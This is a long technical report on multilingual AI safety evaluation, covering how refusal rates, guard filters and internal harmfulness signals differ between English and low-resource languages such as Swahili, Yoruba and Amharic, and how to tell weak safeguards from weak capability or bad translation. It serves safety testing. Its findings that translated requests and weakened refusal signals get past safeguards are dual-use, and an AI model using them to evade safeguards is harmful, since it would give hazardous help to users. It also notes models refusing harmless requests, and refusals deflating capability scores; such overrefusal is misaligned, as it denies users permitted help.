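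On a second set of prompts, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. This time, eight of them were GPT configurations, and there were eight fewer Grok configurations than on the first set. The reversal therefore appears in more than one dataset, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

A model could look safer in Bengali only because it understands less Bengali. To test this, the team used gpt-4.1-mini to flag Grok's responses that showed signs of incomprehension, in English and three low-resource languages. They then recalculated the harm rate without the flagged responses.

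| Language | Harmful before correction (%) | Not understood (%) | Harmful after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 0.6 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 15.4 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 0.7 | 12.5 |

Across the three low-resource languages, 2.2% of responses showed incomprehension. After the correction, Grok was still 6.2 points less safe in English than in Javanese and 9.8 points less safe than in Bengali.

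The audit could find only fairly obvious failures of understanding, because any response that engaged with the content counted as genuine. A vague answer from a model that had half understood the request would have passed. But misunderstanding would have to be far more common to explain the reversal. The corrected harm rates would match the English one only if about 31% of the Javanese responses and 45% of the Bengali ones were failures of understanding. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of responses from models that were least safe in English. The English responses complied in detail, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals. Grok's reversal therefore probably reflects a real difference in refusal.

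The same may not be true of the small open models that Nawal and colleagues tested, which gave failed answers much more often. The audit covered only Grok, apart from a brief comparison with gpt-4.1-mini.

Nobody has yet explained the reversal. Translation may make jailbreaks written in English less effective, as the Korean security tests suggested, but this can't be the whole explanation. Less effective jailbreaks should have made every model look safer in Swahili and Javanese, yet GPT models were often least safe in one of those languages on the same translated prompts. Zhang and colleagues also think this explanation unlikely, partly because the reversal appeared both on the first dataset, which used human translators, and on XSafety, which used machine translation. That is weaker evidence, because machine translation can also make jailbreaks less effective.

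### Prompts that change in translation

Of the non-anchor prompts, 44% were harder to respond to safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. Prompts about theft and weapons tended to have larger gaps than those about discrimination.

Zhang and colleagues found that measured translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Ratings by native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali were even more weakly related to τ. The speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable faults in another 66.

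Translation mattered more for the extreme values. Six of the 50 largest gaps in those three languages involved severe mistranslations, about three times as many as expected by chance. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and its τ was 8.2. Because the test item was faulty, that value is not evidence that safeguards against car theft are weak in Bengali. The same English prompt also accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the whole study, each in a different language. The English slang may have triggered refusals that more neutral wording did not.

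The 1% figure covers only differences between prompts within a language, so it does not show that translation had little effect on safety scores overall. If a translator makes every Swahili prompt slightly less clear, the statistical model assigns the shared change to γ, and no single prompt stands out. Evaluators therefore still need the translation controls.

Some gaps may have cultural causes. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with large gaps and perfect translations, and in 12 they found a foreign concept or a framing that seemed less threatening in their language. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

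### Where the estimates depend on assumptions

The "ability" in this formula is safety, not hazardous knowledge, so a high θ could belong to a knowledgeable model that refuses or to a weak one. The scoring rules add to the ambiguity because the team counted responses as safe if they gave only high-level information that nobody could act on. If a model knows less virology in Swahili than in English, its vaguer answers could raise its δ in Swahili and make its safeguard look stronger. The team treated irrelevant or incoherent answers as missing data, not as safe. Only 0.7% of responses were invalid or missing, so this made little difference for these models.

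The statistical model also separates δ from γ only by assumption. In the worked example, the probability is 0.932 whether γ = 0.3 and δ = 0 or γ = 0 and δ = −0.3. If every AI model's δ in Swahili fell by 0.3 and γ fell by the same amount, every predicted probability would be unchanged. An evaluator can therefore tell from the data that one AI model loses more safety in Swahili than another, but not whether the average loss comes from the AI models or from the language. Zhang and colleagues estimated an average δ of −0.26 outside English, so part of the shared effect of language ended up in δ. An evaluator who read γ alone would misjudge that effect, so it is safer to report the combined shift, γ − δ.

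Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues chose the anchors from the data the anchors were meant to calibrate. They first removed prompts with safety rates below 5% or above 95%. They then compared each remaining prompt's estimated difficulty and discrimination in English with the estimates in every other language, and kept the 40 prompts whose estimates changed least. They used this method because a standard one, which removes unstable items in repeated rounds, left no anchors.

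They tested their method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had changed. It worked well when as many prompts became harder as easier. Even with half the prompts affected, only 4% of the chosen anchors were bad. But when half the prompts became harder and none became easier, 60% of the anchors were bad, compared with 50% for anchors picked at random, because the method treated the shared change as the normal state of the language. With a mix like the one estimated from the real data, 27% were bad, although the estimated mix depended on the original anchors.

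This failure is probably most common in low-resource languages, because poor translation can push many prompts in the same direction. Two other statistical checks suggested that the real anchors were more stable than the other prompts, but even the anchors behaved differently from English in three of the nine languages on average. When the researchers changed the reference language, the lists of the 100 largest gaps typically had only about 55 prompts in common.

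Accurate predictions do not resolve these ambiguities. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the statistical model gives a randomly chosen safe response a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5. When one language was left out of the fitting, the statistical model scored 0.875 on that language, while simpler methods based on each language's average did no better than chance. This is useful for planning tests in a new language, but the statistical model had no data from which to estimate γ, δ or τ for the missing language, so its accuracy must come mainly from its estimates of which AI models and prompts are generally safer. Different splits between γ and δ would also predict equally well. When one model family was left out instead, a simple table of average results for each prompt and language did better than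 the statistical model (0.863 against 0.834).

### Adding a second trait for capability

A statistical model can distinguish weak safeguards from weak capability only if it includes a separate trait for each. Educational researchers already fit models with several traits. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook*, a 2025 guide to analysing university courses, gives the example of mathematical problem-solving and text comprehension.

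The guide (*The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025)) uses compensatory models, which add the traits together so that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That would be wrong for harmful requests, since a model's knowledge of chemistry does not help a user whose request it refuses. Multiplying the probabilities is more suitable:

P(harmful help) = [1 − P(refuses)] × P(succeeds, given an answer)

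P(refuses) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

P(succeeds, given an answer) = σ(κ − d)

In this version, θ and δ describe only refusal. The new trait κ is the model's capability in the language, and d is how much capability the request requires. Evaluators would estimate κ from probes that don't trigger refusals, and refusal from responses that a grader had sorted into refusals and failed answers.

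An invented example shows what the second trait adds. It uses the refusal rates from the earlier calculation and assumes the model knows half as much in the other language.

| | English (%) | Other language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 94.9 | 75.4 |
| Answers that succeed | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| Requests that get harmful help | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| Responses recorded as safe | 95.9 | 90.2 |

If useless answers count as safe, measured safety falls by only 5.7 points, although refusal falls by 19.5 points. A statistical model with one trait would estimate a shift of about 0.9 on its scale, when the true shift in refusal is 1.8.

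No published study appears to have fitted such a model to hazardous capability in several languages. The closest work models parts of the problem. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the standard formula for capabilities but models propensities (how a system tends to behave) separately. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) asks a model the same factual questions twice to estimate how closely its refusals are related to its errors. This resembles combining a refusal test with a refusal-free probe, but the refusals concern questions the model can't answer, not harmful ones.

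*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), which used English prompts, comes closest to identifying the part of a safety score that reflects capability. Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 AI models on 398 requests from HarmBench, a common safety benchmark. A statistical model with three traits, for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, predicted held-out results clearly better than one with a single trait. The first two traits were closely correlated (0.79), but the copyright trait was less closely correlated with either (0.45 and 0.60). Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright results depend mostly on what an AI model has memorised, since a model that never memorised a text can pass as safe without refusing to reproduce it. They had no separate test of what each model had memorised,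 so their copyright trait still mixes memory with refusal.

Stewart and colleagues' results also suggest that a missing trait can create false item gaps. When they matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single safety score, 13 requests seemed to work differently for the two developers. When they matched the models separately for each kind of request, only one request did. They acknowledge that the finer matching may have hidden some real differences. Comparing languages could produce the same error. If models know less chemistry in Swahili, their answers to chemistry requests will more often be useless, and those prompts will appear to have unusually low τ even if the models refuse just as often.

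Zhang and colleagues argue that one safety trait is enough to describe their data, because models that refused one kind of harm generally refused others. The evidence for this was strong in their main dataset but borderline in XSafety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, needed three traits to describe eight benchmarks, which is less surprising because those benchmarks also covered truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests. Neither study tested hazardous capability or shows whether one trait could describe both capability and refusal.

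Fitting the extended model would require a large shared dataset. Evaluators would need results from the same models on both refusal-free and harmful items in every language, with anchors for each set. They would also need to place the two sets on one capability scale, perhaps by giving both to helpful-only models. Estimates from few models can be very unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and found that the 25 prompts of one benchmark that were most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding priors raised this to 68%. Few developers have enough models of their own to fit the extended model.

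## Finding where a safeguard failed

If a model understands harmful requests in Swahili and has the knowledge to answer them, but fewer are refused or blocked than in English, the likely cause is a weak safeguard. The model may have failed to recognise the requests as harmful, or recognised them and answered anyway. In a public product, an external filter (a separate program that screens requests, answers or both) may also have missed them. Retraining the filter won't fix the model's refusals, so the developer needs to know which part failed.

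### Testing the model and the product separately

A tester who uses the public product sees only the combined result of the model and its filters. When a harmful request gets no help, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked it, and the message can look the same either way. When harmful help does get through, both have failed, but the tester can't tell which of them is weaker than in English. The Frontier Model Forum brief says it is unclear across the field whether safety degrades outside English because of the model, the filters or both, and recommends testing the model and the product separately.

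To do this, the evaluator gives the same requests to the bare model, without any filter, and to the deployed product. The product's rate of harmful help is:

P(product helps) = P(bare model helps) × P(filter misses, given that the model helps)

The table shows invented results for 1,000 harmful requests in each case.

| Case | Bare model helps | Filter stops | Product helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 80 | 20 |
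| Weaker refusal | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| Weaker filter | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Weaker refusal, stronger filter | 400 | 380 | 20 |

The product gives harmful help four times as often as it does in English, whether the weaker safeguard is the model's refusals or the filter. In the last row, the product looks as safe as it does in English, but without the filter the model helps with 40% of the requests. This would matter a lot if the developer later released the model for download.

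The evaluator should measure the filter on the harmful requests that the model helps with, not on all harmful requests, because the model and the filter may both miss the same oddly worded ones. If the model helps with 10% of harmful requests and the filter catches half of those, the product as a whole helps with 5%. If the filter catches 80% of all harmful requests, multiplying the model's 10% by the filter's overall miss rate of 20% would give an estimate of only 2%.

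Pairing the results also reveals other differences between the model and the product. If the bare model refuses a request but the product helps with it, something other than the filter must be the reason. The product may use different instructions or another version of the model, or the answer may have varied by chance, so the evaluator should repeat each request several times. Usually only the developer can run the bare version of a commercial model, but outsiders can run the comparison on an open model by adding an openly available filter.

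### How well filters work in other languages

Developers advertise wide language coverage for their filters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, reports that *PolyGuard* covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard 119, and that such filters rely heavily on safety data machine-translated from English. *CREST* (2025) describes a filter meant for 100 languages but trained on only 13.

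In widely used languages, the gaps between a filter's performance in English and in other languages are often small, but they depend on the filter and the test. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a filter developer's comparison, gives F1 scores out of 100 for judging models' answers. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 66.4 in English and 46.8 in Arabic, while the strict version of Qwen3Guard-8B scored 78.4 and 77.2. In another developer's comparison, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 scored almost the same in both languages (62.7 and 62.1), and the older Llama Guard 3 did much worse in English than in Arabic (66.9 against 80.0).

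A filter's size can also affect how much worse it performs outside English. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) reports that two sizes of Llama Guard 3 both scored 98.99 on 100 simple harmful prompts in English, but in Bengali the smaller one scored 75.78 and the larger one 95.29. If these are F1 scores, as the values suggest, both filters caught 98 of the prompts in English, but in Bengali the smaller one caught 61 and the larger one 91.

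The test included no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have had a perfect score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open filter, describes a related fault, in which non-Latin script alone raises the danger score. A filter with this fault would block many Amharic requests, both harmful and harmless. Evaluators therefore need to report missed harm and false alarms separately for each language.

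The largest drops come from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a test in ten African languages. The team used language models to turn questions written by 155 experts in six African countries into sets of rules, and into conversations in which an assistant either followed or broke them. They then machine-translated the rules and conversations. In one condition, they translated only the conversations and left the rules in English. The table gives F1 scores for six of the eight filters.

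| Filter | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and rules translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

The middle condition is probably closest to a real product, since a developer can keep the filter's rules in English whatever language the user writes in. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, translating the conversation lowered its score by 13.6 points, and translating the rules lowered it by another 29.5. Much of its poor result in the last column therefore came from difficulty applying translated rules.

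PolyGuard's steady scores are less reassuring than they look. A filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67 if half of them broke the rules. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard also apply fixed categories of harm, so this test was a poor fit for them even in English.

Translation errors may explain part of the drops. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded translations that scored below 70% on an automatic quality measure, but native speakers checked only 20 items in each of four languages. The test also covers rules on subjects such as health, law and religion. A filter might miss a breach of these rules in Igbo but catch a request about a nerve agent, or the reverse.

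### Reading a harmfulness signal inside the model

After excluding the filter, the evaluator must determine whether the model failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it but failed to act on that. The model's answers look the same in both cases, so researchers have examined its internal activity.

Like Oppong and colleagues, researchers usually subtract the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. A new request's position along the resulting direction is its harmfulness score:

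score = (activity for the request) · (direction)

They evaluate the score by its AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

A high AUC does not mean the model will refuse harmful requests. In an invented example, harmful English requests score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model usually refuses anything above 5. In Swahili, harmful requests score about 4 and harmless ones about −1. The score still separates the two groups almost perfectly, but few harmful Swahili requests score above 5.

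### A signal that is present but too low

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that something like this happens in real models. They gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of a large web collection. The lowest tier contained the six languages with shares below 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

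| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource (%) | Harmful refused, medium (%) | Harmful refused, low-resource (%) | Harmless refused, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

The team calculated the harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages, then used it to score requests in the others. The AUC was mostly above 0.85, even in several languages where the models rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average. Weakening the signal made the models refuse less, and strengthening it made them refuse more. Low-resource languages needed a larger boost. Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures.

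They also tried to repair the safeguard by setting a new cut-off for the score, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, and strengthening the signal for requests above it. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only to 12.7%.

The causes of the remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, the researchers' classifier had wrongly labelled the request harmless in 93.7% of them. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled the request harmful in 67.8% of them, but the model still did not refuse after the boost. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two causes. A better classifier cut-off could therefore fix most of the remaining failures in Gemma but not in Qwen.

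Some of the fall in refusal rates could come from failed answers, because the model judge counted garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals. Only sorting the non-refusals would show whether it does. The average refusal rate for harmless requests depends heavily on Yoruba and drops to about 6.5% without it. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

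### Poorer separation outside English

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, put more emphasis on whether a model recognizes a request as harmful. They tested the same three models, among others, in 14 languages and found that the direction associated with refusal was nearly the same in each. But the models' internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly in some languages than in others. Harmful requests that the models did not refuse tended to lie between the two groups.

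They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when each group is compact and the groups are far apart. In Llama it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.32 for Yoruba. English had the best separation in all three models, which supports their explanation. But Yoruba had a better score than German, and Llama still complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 3.5% in German. Poor separation by this measure therefore can't be the whole explanation.

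The two studies conflict less than the later one's title suggests. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the silhouette score also depends on how far apart the groups are. Two groups can move closer together and stay in the right order, as in the invented Swahili example. Wang and colleagues also looked at the stage where refusal begins, which they describe as "downstream" of recognising harm. A weak signal there could mean that the model recognised the harm earlier but lost the information before that stage.

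The two studies differ more on how large the problem is. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma complied with 56.6% of harmful Yoruba requests, while Aziz and colleagues found that it failed to refuse only 33.4%. Both used the same collection of translated requests. The earlier team translated the answers into English before an automatic classifier judged them, while the later team had them judged in the original language. This difference in scoring may well explain much of the gap.

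### Failures at both steps

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used a stricter comparison. It paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless version made by replacing only the harmful phrase, so both had a similar length and structure. It tested three open models, including Llama and Qwen, in 18 languages grouped into four tiers.

For plain translations, the AUC was at least 0.85 in the top three tiers. The models often complied in Swahili, a third-tier language, even though the signal was readable. In the lowest tier the signal degraded, and for Yoruba and Zulu it was close to chance in the later stages of processing. Ifebi and colleagues classified most failures as "mixed", with both weak recognition and a weak push towards refusal. A few in the lowest tier involved only weak recognition, and none involved only a weak push towards refusal. These labels depend partly on the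 researchers' cut-off for refusal.

This conflicts with the view that safeguard failures in low-resource languages are mainly failures to act. The choice of harmless requests may explain the conflict. Aziz and colleagues used everyday instructions, which differ from harmful requests in subject and style as well as harmfulness, so a method that detects only alarming words could separate the two groups without detecting harm.

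Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this explanation. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activity in English and applied it to nine other languages. The easy test compared harmful requests with everyday instructions. The hard test used XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B in six languages.

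| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The signal seems to work almost as well after translation into Amharic on the easy test, but it is barely better than guessing on the hard test. Aya Expanse, a model from another developer, showed the same pattern.

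Bad translation is unlikely to be the full explanation. When Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English, the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions were about equally close to the originals. Yet the AUC in Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Languages whose text the models split into more pieces also tended to have larger drops, but with only nine languages, the researchers couldn't separate this effect from the effect of scarce training data.

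Both the harmful and the harmless requests changed between the experiment's easy and hard tests, so the change in the harmless ones may not account for the whole drop. The paper also describes the two halves of XSTest inconsistently, at one point calling the harmful half "safe requests". Still, the result agrees with the one from *Minionese*, where the harmless requests also closely resembled the harmful ones.

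Taken together, the studies make it unlikely that these models entirely fail to recognize harm in most low-resource languages. They can often tell a blatantly harmful request from an ordinary one and still fail to refuse it. But they recognize harm less well than in English, and in languages such as Amharic and Yoruba they probably fail at both recognition and refusal. Either failure could explain the weak refusal signals that Oppong and colleagues found in four African languages.

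### The limits of a readable signal

A model can recognise a request about a nerve agent as dangerous from a few words, without knowing any of the chemistry. The strength of the harmfulness signal in Swahili is therefore no evidence of whether the model has hazardous capability in Swahili. The requests in these studies covered general misconduct, so evaluators would have to repeat the measurements on weapons and cyber requests.

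Researchers may be able to read a signal that the model doesn't use. A classifier can pick up any consistent difference between two sets of requests, including their length, which alone gave an AUC of 0.688 in the easy test by Balani and Panda. Experiments that change the signal are stronger evidence because they show that it can affect refusal. But earlier research in English found that strengthening such a signal can make a model refuse harmless requests, so causing a refusal this way does not prove that the model had recognised the harm by itself.

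These internal studies all used open models, and the results described here come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Much larger models may fail differently, and commercial models do not always follow the same pattern across languages. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, more than a third of the commercial configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Outsiders also can't read the internal activity of a commercial model, but they can ask it whether each request is harmful and compare its answer with how it responds to the request itself, as Nawal and colleagues did in their comprehension probe. If the model calls a Swahili request harmful but helps with it anyway, it probably failed to act on what it recognised. If it calls the request harmless, that is weaker evidence of where the safeguard failed, because a direct question about harm may not draw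 on the same internal signal as a refusal.

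## Reading the checks together, and the cost of a wrong diagnosis

No single check can establish why a model scores differently in another language, but some combinations of results point fairly clearly to one cause. The table uses four results: the model's refusal rate on harmful requests it has understood, its accuracy on a refusal-free probe, its paired answers to the same questions, and its score on English questions translated into the other language and back. The round-trip column compares this last score with the score on the original English questions. The other columns compare the other language with English.

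| Refusal | Refusal-free accuracy | Paired answers | Round-trip score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Lower | Many right only in English | Same | Less usable knowledge |
| Lower | Same | Mostly agree | Same | Weaker refusal |
| Higher | Same | Mostly agree | Same | Stronger refusal, or general reluctance if the model also refuses more harmless requests |
| Same | Lower | Many right only in English | Lower | Translation fault, perhaps with less usable knowledge |
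| Lower | Lower | Many right only in English | Same | Weaker refusal and less usable knowledge, which can cancel out in the harm rate |
| Higher | Lower | Many right only in English | Same | Stronger refusal and less usable knowledge, unless the probe itself provokes refusals |
| Same | Same | Many right in only one language, in both directions | Same | Unstable answers, or facts documented in different languages |
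| Same | Same | Mostly agree | Same | No difference in knowledge or refusal, so a gap in the harm rate points to the scorer or to trouble writing in the language |

"Usable" knowledge here means what the model can produce when asked in that language. Experts need to rate the translated items even when the round-trip score is unchanged. The table doesn't cover models that have been through unlearning. For those, the evaluator also needs the scores from before unlearning.

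### A case worked through every check

Suppose an evaluator gives a released model 400 harmful requests in English and the same 400 in Swahili. The table lists invented results in the order the evaluator obtains them. Faulty items and a poor judge distort every later figure, so the evaluator deals with those first.

| Stage | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers found by the model judge, all 400 requests | 50 (12.5%) | 38 (9.5%) |
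| Harmful answers found by the judge, 360 faithful requests | 45 (12.5%) | 36 (10.0%) |
| Harmful answers found by human reviewers, same 360 | 45 (12.5%) | 48 (13.3%) |
| Requests the model understood | 360 (100%) | 300 (83%) |
| Refusals among understood requests | 306 (85%) | 180 (60%) |
| Harmful answers among attempts at understood requests | 45 of 54 (83%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |

The harm rates in the two languages are almost equal after human reviewers add 12 harmful answers that the judge missed. The judge's results alone make the model look slightly safer in Swahili. The corrected rates are close even though the model refuses far fewer of the Swahili requests it understands, because its attempts to answer them are much less useful.

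The 300 requests that the model understood in Swahili may be unusually plain, so restricting the refusal rate to them could mislead. The evaluator therefore checks the English refusal rate on the same 300 and finds it is still 85%. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* applied a similar restriction to Gemini, which had recovered the full content of 70.4% of the prompts. Changing which parts of a prompt were translated had an estimated effect of 5.3 points before the restriction, and 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese after it. In an earlier pilot, the restriction cut an estimated effect on unsafe answers from 7.2 points to 3.8. The paper treats the restriction only as a secondary check, because translation itself changes which prompts the model understands.

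The evaluator next gives the model 400 four-option questions on related knowledge, after experts have corrected the translations. The model scores 80% in English and 58% in Swahili, and it refuses fewer than 1% of the questions in either language. It scores 77% on the round-trip questions, so translation errors probably explain only a few points of the 22-point gap. The model answers 222 questions correctly in both languages, 98 only in English, 10 only in Swahili and 70 in neither.

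The evaluator then asks the 98 English-only questions ten more times in Swahili and takes the most common answer to each. The model gets 30 right when it answers directly and 68 right when it first translates the question into English. It still gets the other 232 right after translating them. A Swahili speaker who tells the model to translate first would get correct answers to 300 of the 400 questions, or 75%, which is close to the English score.

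One result is still ambiguous. The model understood and didn't refuse 120 Swahili requests, but 72 of its answers weren't harmful. Reviewers label 22 of these garbled or off-topic and the other 50 fluent but too general to use. The model might be unable to explain the details in Swahili, or it might be withholding them. As a control, the evaluator asks 120 harmless technical questions of similar difficulty in Swahili. The model's answers are too general for 42 of these questions (35%), compared with 50 of the 120 harmful requests (42%). The margin of error on that 7-point difference is about 12 points, so the evaluator still can't tell which explanation is right.

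The evaluator can still estimate a range for how often the model withheld help. If none of the 50 general answers was deliberate, the model withheld help on 60% of the Swahili requests it understood. If all 50 were, it withheld help on 77%. In English, the same calculation gives 85% to 87.5%. The safeguard is weaker in Swahili either way, but the drop could be anywhere from 8 to 28 points. A developer could narrow this range by giving the 50 requests to a helpful-only version of the model. If that version is just as vague in Swahili, the general answers were probably due to a lack of ability.

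Finally, the evaluator asks the model to classify each of the 120 requests it did not refuse as harmful or not, and it classifies 90 as harmful. In most of these failures, therefore, the model seems to have recognised the harm but not refused. The developer should strengthen refusal in Swahili or add a filter that works in that language. For the capability assessment, the evaluator should use the 75% or the English 80%, not the 58%.

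### Weak capability mistaken for strong safeguards

A model that barely understands a language gives little harmful help in it, and an evaluator may wrongly credit its safeguards. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), human annotators rated six models' answers in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin separately for refusal, harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Qwen3 32B had the lowest attack success rate in Yoruba, at 1%. By that measure alone it would look like the safest model, but the comprehension ratings showed that it had understood almost none of the prompts. Nawal and colleagues found a similar pattern in small open models, though in commercial models the harm rate rose outside English.

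This mistake misdirects safety work. The developer releases the model in Yoruba without further refusal training and may leave the language out of the next round of tests. The test result then stops being reassuring once the model's Yoruba improves, and developers are trying to improve it. In the invented case, suppose the next version understands every Swahili request and answers as well as it does in English, but still refuses only 60%. Its harm rate would rise from 13% to 33% with no change in the safeguard.

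Commercial models may already have lost much of this accidental protection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it published a report on the model's tests, called a system card. The card includes a table of several models' accuracy on Global MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
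| English | 91.8 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Swahili | 83.4 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Hausa | 79.0 | 85.7 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 89.9 |
| Yoruba | 76.9 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 88.4 |
| Igbo | 71.9 | 81.3 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 89.3 |

Sonnet 4.6 was about 20 points less accurate in Igbo than in English, while the gap was 10 points for Opus 4.8 and 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who had relied on Sonnet's weak Igbo for safety would have had much less reason to do so with the other two models. The scores come from multiple-choice questions, which Anthropic cautions may not capture fluency, so the models could still write poor Igbo. Even so, an evaluator should make any assurance based on weak language ability conditional, and repeat the safeguard test when accuracy in the language rises.

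### Weak safeguards mistaken for high capability

An evaluator who counts harmful answers may also conclude that a model is more capable in a language when it only refuses less often. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, estimated that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. If the model were equally capable in Igala and English, so that its attempts were equally useful, it would still give harmful help 6.5 times as often in Igala, because it would attempt 65% of the requests instead of 10%.

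The benchmark had only 14 prompts per language, so a single answer shifts a language's rate by 7 points. The fall from English to Igala is too large to be chance, but the order of the four African languages could be due to chance. The benchmark links that order to how much text each language has online, which is plausible, but establishing it would take many more prompts. The model may also have misunderstood some of the prompts it didn't refuse.

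A developer who mistakes weak safeguards in Hausa for unusual capability might delay the release, commission expert trials or try to make the model unlearn the dangerous knowledge. Delay and trials would not make the model refuse more often in Hausa. Unlearning might reduce the harm, but it could also damage the model's Hausa and leave the knowledge available in other languages. Refusal training or a better filter would address the weak safeguards and probably cost less.

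### Bad translation mistaken for ignorance

Suppose a developer plans stricter protections for any model that scores at least 60% on a hazardous-knowledge test. A model would score 70% on a well-translated Korean version, but in the version the developer uses, 30% of the items are translated so badly that the model can only guess among four options. Its expected score is then 0.70 × 70 + 0.30 × 25 = 56.5%, and the developer wrongly concludes that it doesn't need the stricter protections.

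The low score understates the hazard because it reflects the test's garbled Korean, not a weakness in the model. A Korean speaker who wants dangerous help will write natural Korean. If the developer treats the score as a finding about Korean in general, it may also drop the language from the deeper testing that would have exposed the error.

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake. One who blames every gap on translation may overlook a real gap and spend months rewriting sound items. The Frontier Model Forum brief recommends reporting results by language, harm category, attack method and disagreement between raters instead of as one overall score. Publishing this detail makes translation faults easier for others to find.

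### Refusals mistaken for ignorance

A model that refuses test questions gets a lower capability score, and if the score is near a threshold, even a few refusals can drop it below. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports two sets of long virology tasks, on which Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. On the first set, losing 0.3% of its credit to refusals would have put it below 0.80.

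To keep refusals from hiding a model's capability, Anthropic runs its automated biological tests on several snapshots from training and on a helpful-only version, and reports the highest score. If an evaluator translates such a test into Korean and gives it only to the released model, a lower Korean score could come from refusals that the English testing had avoided.

The error can be large in cyber tests. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 a test called OSS-Fuzz, in which a model looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software and tries to exploit them. The model reached the second of five grades on 18.1% of targets without safeguards and on 4.9% with them. Someone who took 4.9% as a measure of the model's capability would underestimate it almost fourfold.

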